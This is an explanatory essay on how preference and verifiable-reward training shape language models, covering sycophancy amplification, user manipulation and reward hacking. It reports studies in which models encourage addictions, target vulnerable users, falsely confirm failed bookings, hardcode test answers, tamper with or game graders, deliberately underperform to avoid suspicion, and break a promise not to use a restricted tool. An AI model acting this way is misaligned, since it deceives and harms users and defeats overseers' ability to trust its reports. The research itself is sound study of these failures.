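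Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, object that agreeing with someone is often correct. They graded how strongly each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and separately recorded whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. The gap between these two shares was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

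Much of this preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. When the user was wrong, the datasets differed sharply. For mistaken claims about morals and personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3. It is therefore too strong to say that people prefer flattery. But even a justified preference for agreement may cause trouble, because a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right could learn to reward agreement in general.

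### When optimisation enlarges a small bias

Training can magnify a preference of a few percentage points, as in the example of the strained raters. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training magnifies sycophancy. They assume that training finds the policy that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty, and they consider prompts in which the user believes something false. Some of the starting model's possible answers agree with the user, and others correct the mistake. Each answer is weighted by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average weight of the agreeing answers is higher than that of the correcting answers.

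When training is gentle, agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, however small the difference.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and all its agreeing answers are equally good, as are all its correcting ones. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.2 points higher. The ideal policy then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2/β):

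| KL penalty β | Agreement if raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time | Agreement if they choose it 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.5% |

The same training can make a model much more or much less sycophantic, depending on whether raters prefer the sycophantic answer more or less than half the time. The effect also depends on the starting model. If it agrees with the false claim 0.1% of the time, training with a β of 0.1 raises this to just 0.7%, because there is little agreement to amplify.

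Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction in which agreement changes. Suppose every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and one in ten is unusually charming and has a reward of 3. Correction has the higher average reward, so weak optimisation (β = 2) reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. With β at 0.5, the few charming answers outweigh the rest and agreement rises to 58%. A developer who checked for sycophancy early in training would therefore see it decreasing.

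Even when most raters prefer agreement, it doesn't always earn a higher average reward than correction. The average reward depends on the log-odds of raters' choices, so a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If raters choose agreement over correction 55% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairings but only 5% of the time in the rest, correction still has the higher average reward.

To see how common the dangerous case is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. Agreement had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts. They then used best-of-n sampling on answers the model wrote freely. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as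 the theory predicted.

This helps explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues reported. Some kinds of sycophancy declined when they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but others increased during reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the preference labels are not its only source.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people with a false belief will tend to like answers that share it. This is untested, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings do come from the users who wrote the prompts. The large bias on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fits the idea, although the three datasets also differ in their instructions and subject matter.

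### Giving raters a critic

If raters miss flaws because checking takes too long, a second model can point the flaws out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write short criticisms of summaries. Raters who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws. They also found the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading. Larger models wrote more convincing summaries but also better criticisms. The models still seemed able to recognise some flaws that they didn't mention.

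*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested model critics in a setting closer to commercial training. The critics found more bugs in model-written code than contractors paid to review it, and people preferred a critic's comments to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. The critics also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a rater into rejecting good code. Contractors working with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

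Both results are good evidence that raters can do better with help. They are weaker evidence that preference training would become safer, because they concern the flaws people found, not the behaviour of a policy trained on the improved labels. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that survived training because raters kept missing it. Since the critics in the second project also learned from human preferences, they could be rewarded for criticism that merely sounds right.

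Giving raters more time is the more obvious remedy. The reading task's answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers can apparently settle such questions. But more time would cost more, and Wen and colleagues already paid $1.50 to $3 for each three-minute judgment, at least two hundred times what an Atari comparison cost in 2017. Expertise did help detect the problem in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was off, but the company overruled them.

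### Taking points off for agreement

Another repair changes the reward instead of the labels. Shapira and colleagues propose deducting a fixed amount from any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right deduction keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising above the starting model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. In the 55% example, the deduction is 0.2 points, which exactly cancels the raters' bias. In the example with a few charming answers, it is 0.86 points when β is 0.5 and zero when β is 2.

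The guarantee is modest because a model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. The researchers did not train a model with the penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

The developer needs a program that can tell when the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees with the error, because punishing all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right. The program also becomes part of the reward, so the model can exploit the program's mistakes, for example by supporting a false belief through omission.

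Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. One set had the judge reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They chose 20 values likely to cause trouble and, for each, trained a 3-billion-parameter model once with instructions emphasising the value and once with instructions favouring its opposite.

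The emphasised versions agreed inappropriately with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. Values picked at random raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others, so the problem was how particular instructions defined a good answer.

### How models scored in 2026

A release test for sycophancy would at least have given OpenAI's testers a score to weigh against the favourable user trial. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested for sycophancy with their SycoDrift set of 3,298 messages, in which a user makes a doubtful claim, often with pressure such as flattery, hostility or an appeal to authority. An automatic grader checks whether the model's answer challenges the claim when it should.

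Across 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Current training methods therefore don't inevitably produce sycophancy, though the comparison doesn't show which differences in training kept the rate low in some models. Models agreed inappropriately most often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, at an average rate of 34.2%, compared with 14.0% for users who seemed open to it.

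The researchers then placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, as a chatbot with memory might. Every model became more sycophantic, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, and these results suggest that a release test without user information will miss part of the problem.

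The test uses synthetic users, and each message was written to provoke agreement, so the scores don't estimate how often the models flatter real users. The grader disagreed with human judges on 7% to 8% of the examples used to check it. That is accurate enough to separate a model that gives in half the time from one that almost never does, but not to rank models whose scores are a few points apart.

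## Text can be reset but people cannot

Restarting a game in an Atari emulator resets everything that affects the score. In preference training, the score depends on a text and on the person who reads it. A program can restore the text exactly, but the reader remembers the first version, expects payment for reading a second, and may have changed their mind in between.

### Starting from the middle of an answer

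A language model generates each token based on the text so far, so a developer can return it to any earlier point by reloading that text. An Atari emulator can also return to an earlier point, but it sometimes repeats the previous move at random, which makes the result of a new move uncertain. Adding a given token to a given text, by contrast, always produces the same new text and requires no emulator.

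Most preference training resets text only to the prompt. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, DR-PO, that also resets to the middle of an answer. It takes an answer from a dataset, cuts it off at a random point, and gives the policy the prompt and the partial answer to complete. Training then proceeds as in ordinary PPO.

Starting in the middle of an answer lets the policy practise continuing good openings that it would rarely write itself. It also helps identify which part earned the reward, because if two answers share an opening, any difference in their scores must come from what follows.

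Chang and colleagues tested DR-PO on Reddit summaries with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, using partial summaries written by people. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for ordinary PPO and 52.6% for DPO. DR-PO and PPO were almost the same KL distance from the starting model, and DR-PO needed no extra computation. In another test, the win rate was 60.7% when every episode began at the prompt, 66.5% when half began partway through a summary, and 68.5% when all did. These last figures are from single runs, and the win rate did not rise smoothly.

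The human-written openings may explain part of the gain, since PPO did not train on them at this stage. They also limit the method. Chang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, DR-PO does at least as well as any policy whose answers the dataset covers, but the proof does not cover kinds of answer missing from the dataset.

### One action or fifty

A fifty-token summary can count as fifty actions or as one. PPO normally treats every token as an action and every partial answer as a new state. It therefore trains a critic to predict the finished answer's reward from a partial answer. These predictions make the updates less noisy but also introduce errors.

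Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that preference training rarely needs this machinery. The reward model gives one score, after the last token, and nothing unpredictable happens between tokens. They treat the whole answer as a single action, which makes training a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines: one choice, then one reward. This allows them to use REINFORCE, a much older and simpler algorithm, which moves the policy's parameters in the direction

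(R − b) × ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the reward for answer y after the KL penalty, b is a baseline, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the answer more probable. An answer that beats the baseline becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. The baseline can simply be the average of past rewards.

A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has the policy answer the same prompt several times and compares each answer's score with the average of the others. If four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last is compared with an average of 2 and gets +4, while the first is compared with 3.67 and gets −2.67. RLOO needs no critic, but it must replay the prompt, which takes only computing time when a reward model judges the answers.

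REINFORCE has a reputation for being too noisy to train language models. Ahmadian and colleagues think this reputation came from experiments with random or weak starting models, which spread their probability over an enormous number of possible tokens. A capable starting model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so the updates vary less. In their tests, PPO earned the most reward when it relied least on the critic's predictions of later reward. PPO also limits large changes to the policy, but this limit applied less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm.

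They then compared the methods on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers from the datasets:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia model | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE with an average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
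| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

REINFORCE beat PPO in all three settings, though it lost to DPO on dialogue. Its largest lead over PPO may be due as much to that PPO run as to the algorithm, because the run's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimisation, which a more efficient optimiser may reach sooner.

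These results don't conflict with DR-PO, even though REINFORCE ignores partial answers and DR-PO starts from them. DR-PO changes which texts the policy trains on, while REINFORCE changes how scores are used to update it.

### When the answer changes the reader

Treating an answer as a single action makes sense if nothing happens after it, but in a conversation the user replies. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot as a game: the conversation so far is the state, the chatbot's messages are its actions, and the user's replies determine how the state changes. The paper warns that a single response can't be separated from a long exchange, and that its influence on the user may last well beyond that exchange.

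Suppose a developer wants to know whether a different fifth message would have led to a better conversation. The software can reload the first four messages instantly. But the first user has already read the old fifth message and reacted to it, and a new user has different tastes and knowledge. Either user has to spend time on another conversation, and usually has to be paid for it.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues work out what can go wrong when the user changes. They replace the usual reward function with a family of functions, R_θ(s, a, s′), each giving the value that a person in state of mind θ places on action a when it leads from situation s to situation s′. The state of mind includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it along with the situation. The same person in two different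 states of mind can therefore give the same event different scores.

In their main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one +100. If the system does nothing for a step, he goes back to his old self. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and that the system shows him conspiracy theories for ten steps in a row:

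| Whose judgment counts | Total reward for ten steps |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = +800 |

If Bob judges each step as it happens, the system loses 100 points by converting him, recovers them on the second step and comes out ahead from the third. If only his final judgment counts, converting him raises its score even when there is just one step. In both cases, the system scores well by changing what Bob wants.

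Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here. But if he had been a believer at the start, the best policy would be to keep him one, and to convert him again if he drifted away. Using initial preferences also doesn't rule out harmful influence. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life and scores every further step −10.

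Carroll and colleagues see all three choices in existing systems. Recommender systems count clicks as they happen, which is close to judging each step. Ordinary preference training resembles the final judgment, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when any flattery or false confidence has already had its effect. A therapy chatbot trained over long conversations against a frozen model of one patient's preferences would use the patient's initial preferences.

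A system that planned only a step or two ahead would gain nothing from converting Bob. But it would still use clickbait, which earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later. Longer planning discourages clickbait because it takes that later loss into account. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should discourage flattery that users come to resent, but it could increase the reward for making a lasting change in a user who comes to like the change.

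Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. Under the strictest, a policy is acceptable only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing. This objective would also exclude a lot of teaching and therapy, which are supposed to change people. Somebody has to make a moral judgment about which changes are acceptable, because Bob's scores could equally describe someone who dreads exercise at first and comes to enjoy it. The examples are invented and assume that the designer knows exactly how each version of the person would score everything, so they show what an ideal optimiser would do rather than how often real training does it.

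### Training on thumbs from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would teach a model harmful ways to win approval. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and trained it on ratings from simulated users. In most settings the simulated user was another copy of the same model, which rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The top-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The model trained on these using KTO, a method that needs only separate good and bad examples, not paired comparisons. It then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated.

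Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote nearly 130,000 different openings for four kinds of conversation. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling. Others were unsure whether to try something risky, asked about politics, or wanted to book a ticket through a tool that always failed.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged addictions, left out the dangers of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it told the user, who could not see the error message, that the booking had succeeded. Most of this behaviour exploits what users already want or cannot see, so it is less drastic than converting Bob. The advice on risky choices is closest to his case, because it leads users to do something that then changes how they rate the rest of the conversation. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with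 up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

Not everyone with an addiction would reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues divided the users with harmful habits into vulnerable users, who rewarded encouragement, and others, who did not. Each conversation came with a short profile of the user, and the vulnerable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This also happened when the profiles did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

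Limiting vulnerable users to 2% gave little protection because the model could treat them differently from everyone else. Encouraging all users would have lost reward with the other 98%, but a model that can tell the groups apart can gain reward by encouraging only the vulnerable users, without losing any from the rest. This targeting is also hard to detect, since a model that misbehaved with every vulnerable user and nobody else would show a problem in only one conversation in fifty. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

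### Repairs that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But the model's scores on the standard safety tests improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought the repair had worked.

They also had GPT-4o-mini check each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In two of the settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to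 talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. This is harder for users to detect than a false confirmation, which would come to light when the traveller had no ticket.

The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but it can't show how many there are, because the researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulated users' instructions. Some of the settings were also artificial, with a booking tool that never worked and users who always had a good experience after taking the risky option. Conversations lasted only one or two turns because training became unstable with longer ones. The simulated user was usually a copy of the starting model, so the policy may have exploited quirks of that model that people don't share.

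Williams and colleagues point out that repeating the study with real people would be very expensive and could be unethical. The closest human evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose raters accepted more wrong answers from the model after its training. Those raters were harder to target than users would be, because the model knew nothing about them individually.

### Can a simulated user replace a real one?

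A simulated user restores most of the advantages of a game. A program can erase the simulated user's memory, return it to the fifth message and try a different reply, repeating this a thousand times with computing as the only expense. *SimulatorArena* (2025) still describes conversations with real users as the gold standard for testing chatbots over several turns, although they are expensive. The value of a simulated user depends on how closely it behaves like a person.

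The most thorough comparison so far is Zhou, Sun and colleagues' *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). In the τ-bench test, an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, across 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. An index from 0 to 100 combined six measures: writing style, how users gave information, how they asked for clarification, how they reacted to mistakes, how often the agent succeeded with them, and how they rated it.

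The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too polite and too much alike. They gave all their details at the start and tended to change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also rated the agent too highly, with GPT-5.1 overrating its overall performance by 18% of the rating scale and its resemblance to a human by 55%.

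Better language models did not reliably make better simulated users, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models built to simulate users or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2, lower than most of the general models in the main results. The study may understate the gap between simulated and real customers, because its human customers were paid volunteers following a script, and someone whose own flight has been cancelled would probably be less patient. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), which put people and simulated users through almost identical conversations, also found significant differences between them, along with some similarities.

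Asking a model to be more realistic seems to achieve little. *AutoSim* (2026) studied simulated users of a conversational search engine, who wrote 37.5 words per message on average, compared with 12.8 for real users. Short instructions, examples of real messages and repeated rewriting of the prompt improved the averages. But given one real and one simulated session, a classifier could still tell which was which at least 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Editing the model's weights closed this gap and also removed a bias in the evaluation. The poor results of the specialised simulators on τ-bench suggest that changing a model's weights does not guarantee realism in other tasks.

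The same search simulator judged the relevance of passages much as official human assessors did, even before its behaviour was corrected. A simulator can therefore judge a narrow question well and still be a poor imitation of the person asking it. Both abilities matter for training. A policy trained with patient simulated customers gets little experience of angry or confused ones, and a policy trained against a simulator that judges too generously can exploit that generosity, much as it would exploit a frozen reward model.

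None of the measures on τ-bench tests whether a simulated user's wishes change during a conversation as a person's would, which is what Bob's case depends on. A simulated user whose wishes never change would make a manipulative policy look harmless, and one whose wishes change too easily would reward manipulation that fails on real people. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which users were vulnerable, which is reasonable for a stress test. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot affects its actual users still has to study them over time, and can do so only once with each person.

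## The return to automatically checked rewards

A simulated user lets developers repeat an interaction as often as they like, as in a game, but loses some realism. Mathematics and programming tasks allow the same repetition without a simulated user, because a program can check the answers. A *verifiable reward* is a reward based on this kind of automatic check. The check may compare an answer with a known correct one, or run code through *unit tests*, which give the code chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

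The approach spread quickly after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who thought that R1 might have influenced almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models in some way.

### How DeepSeek scored five million attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, began as a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to continue text. It went straight to reinforcement learning without first training on example answers, and its reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format.

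For a mathematics question, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, a compiler ran the model's code against a set of test cases. The format reward required the model to use tags to separate its reasoning from its answer, but neither this reward nor the correctness checks specified how the model should reason.

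On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its work.

The set-up has most of what made Pong convenient. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout training, success was defined, and attempts could be repeated at little expense. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored attempts. At $1.50 each, the least that Wen and colleagues paid for a three-minute judgment, human verdicts would have cost about $8 million.

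DeepSeek also relaxed the KL penalty to give the policy more room to explore while keeping training stable. It set the coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to a recent version of itself, but did not limit how far it could move over the whole run. That would be reckless with a reward model, but a boxed answer that matches the reference is correct however strange the preceding text is.

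Repeated attempts are practical only when each one can be checked quickly. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

### One correct attempt out of four

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question, much as RLOO does. The advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

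Suppose the model tries a question four times and only the first attempt is correct, so the accuracy rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. Training makes the text of the first attempt more likely and the text of the other three somewhat less likely.

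| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives the most weight to a rare success on a hard question and to a rare failure on an easy one. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, their rewards don't differ, so the model has nothing to learn from. The format reward likewise stops affecting training once every attempt earns it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, reports that one team's format reward reached its maximum early, within about 60 steps.

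The method depends on a starting model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 16 attempts have a 93% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the question once in a thousand attempts, that chance falls to 1.6%, and the model learns almost nothing from the question. Atari agents had the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge.

GRPO needs no critic. Guo and colleagues argue that a critic is particularly hard to train for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it wrote at the start, so a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward. In their comparison on a smaller model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO but nearly caught up after careful tuning. Dropping the critic also saves the memory and computation of a second large network, which seems to have mattered at least as much as accuracy.

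DeepSeek says it used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computing power and complicated the process. This was a sound decision given other researchers' measurements of over-optimisation. DeepSeek planned to run more than twice as many episodes as Ziegler's team, with a far weaker limit on how far the policy could move, so the policy would have had plenty of time to exploit any flaw in a learned reward.

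### Where preferences remained

R1-Zero's output was hard to read, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. DeepSeek tried to make the second model, R1, something people would want to use, and human taste influenced its development at several points.

Annotators first rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model imitated their rewriting to produce more examples, people checked the results, and the new model trained on them before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then added a third reward, equal to the proportion of words in the right language. The reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read, so the formula encodes a human preference.

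DeepSeek used learned preference rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. It added reward models for helpfulness and safety to the automatic checks, and found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, adds that preference rewards were feasible then only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

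The helpfulness model learned human preferences only indirectly, from 66,000 pairs of answers compared by DeepSeek-V3, another language model.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A checker tests only what its author thought to test. Suppose three unit tests check a function that sorts lists. A program that recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers will pass every time, because the rule is fixed, but it can't sort any other list. The reward for the CoastRunners boat was also stable but incomplete.

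DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess earned the full accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. A correct letter earned that reward even if the reasoning behind it was bad. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine.

DeepSeek prepared some of its example answers using 7,655 competition programming problems whose official tests were not public. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests. The researchers discarded any test that a known correct program failed, and kept a selection that caught known incorrect programs. The procedure is sensible, but it selects tests for mistakes programmers have already made, and a heavily optimised policy may find others that the tests miss.

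Models do exploit such gaps. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes current models as routinely hardcoding the answers to test cases, training on test sets and playing down problems in their work, though it doesn't say how often. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes an experiment that trained models in four environments, each built with a different loophole. In one the model could tamper with its reward, and in another it evaluated itself. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

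Some models do more than exploit a weak test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a version of OpenAI's o3 that came across a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant text-handling code to its program because the script checked for it. The study also recounts a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

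Reinforcement learning in games assumed that the player couldn't alter the scoring. This was true of Atari agents, but a coding agent can open files and run commands, often on the same machine as the program that grades it. Developers therefore have to actively protect that program from tampering.

On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 versions took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. The models reasoned openly about the grader in only 30% to 32%, so some of the actions came without any explanation. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use because the tests put graders in plain view. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, but being aware of a grader is far from cheating.

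### Learning what the grader wants

A model may hardcode test answers out of habit, without having any beliefs about the grader. *Reward-seeking* is more general, because the model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. This matters for a chatbot because its grader stands in for other people, but it hardly matters in Pong, where a player who cares only about the score plays the game as intended.

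The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, written like news articles or academic papers, which implied that graders reward *list comprehensions* (a compact way of building a list in the Python language) while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

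grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (share when the grader dislikes them)

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user would show a negative gap, and one that ignored both would show a gap near zero. Using two opposed copies also rules out the simpler explanation that reading about comprehensions makes a model write more of them. The researchers taught the beliefs through training rather than in the prompt because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

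They applied this to several versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gaps changed much less when the documents set users against developers, or either against a fictional European regulation. Training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

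In a more serious test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it. The documents were now about honesty and task completion, and OpenAI's leadership always wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
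|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Telling it that graders reward completion changed little, while telling it that they reward honesty lowered the rate to 9%, as one would expect if the model already assumed that graders rewarded finishing the task. The 9% rate is only partly reassuring, since the model's honesty depended on a belief about grading and might disappear with it.

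The researchers checked the measure on models whose aims they knew. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 33 points on the comprehension tests, and a version of it that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had a gap of 86. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, they report that a second cheating model moved far less, which agreed with Redwood's impression that the cheating was less firmly established in that model.

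All the o3 results come from one company's training run, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, but did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce the effect, or o3 may have been unusual. On present evidence, training on checked rewards can produce reward-seeking but does not always do so.

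The measure may also miss some reward-seeking. Højmark's team saw models identify the conflict between grader and user as a test and side with the user for that reason. OpenAI reports that by the end of capabilities training, some models' reasoning about evaluation had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. The usual fix, more training on the cases where a model fails, is also weak here, because a reward-seeking model can earn full reward in those cases by correctly guessing what the grader rewards.

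### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Nobody at OpenAI rewarded o3 for thinking about graders. A trait can spread anyway if it tends to accompany success, as *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form it is

change in how common a trait is = covariance of the trait with success / average success

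Suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time. If training copies attempts in proportion to their success, the trait's share rises to 11.8% after one round, about 41% after ten and 81% after twenty. The study confirmed this effect in a small artificial task. It gave each possible action a hidden quality, rewarded only that quality, and attached a trait correlated with it. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no available action displayed the trait, training had no effect on it because there were no examples to reinforce.

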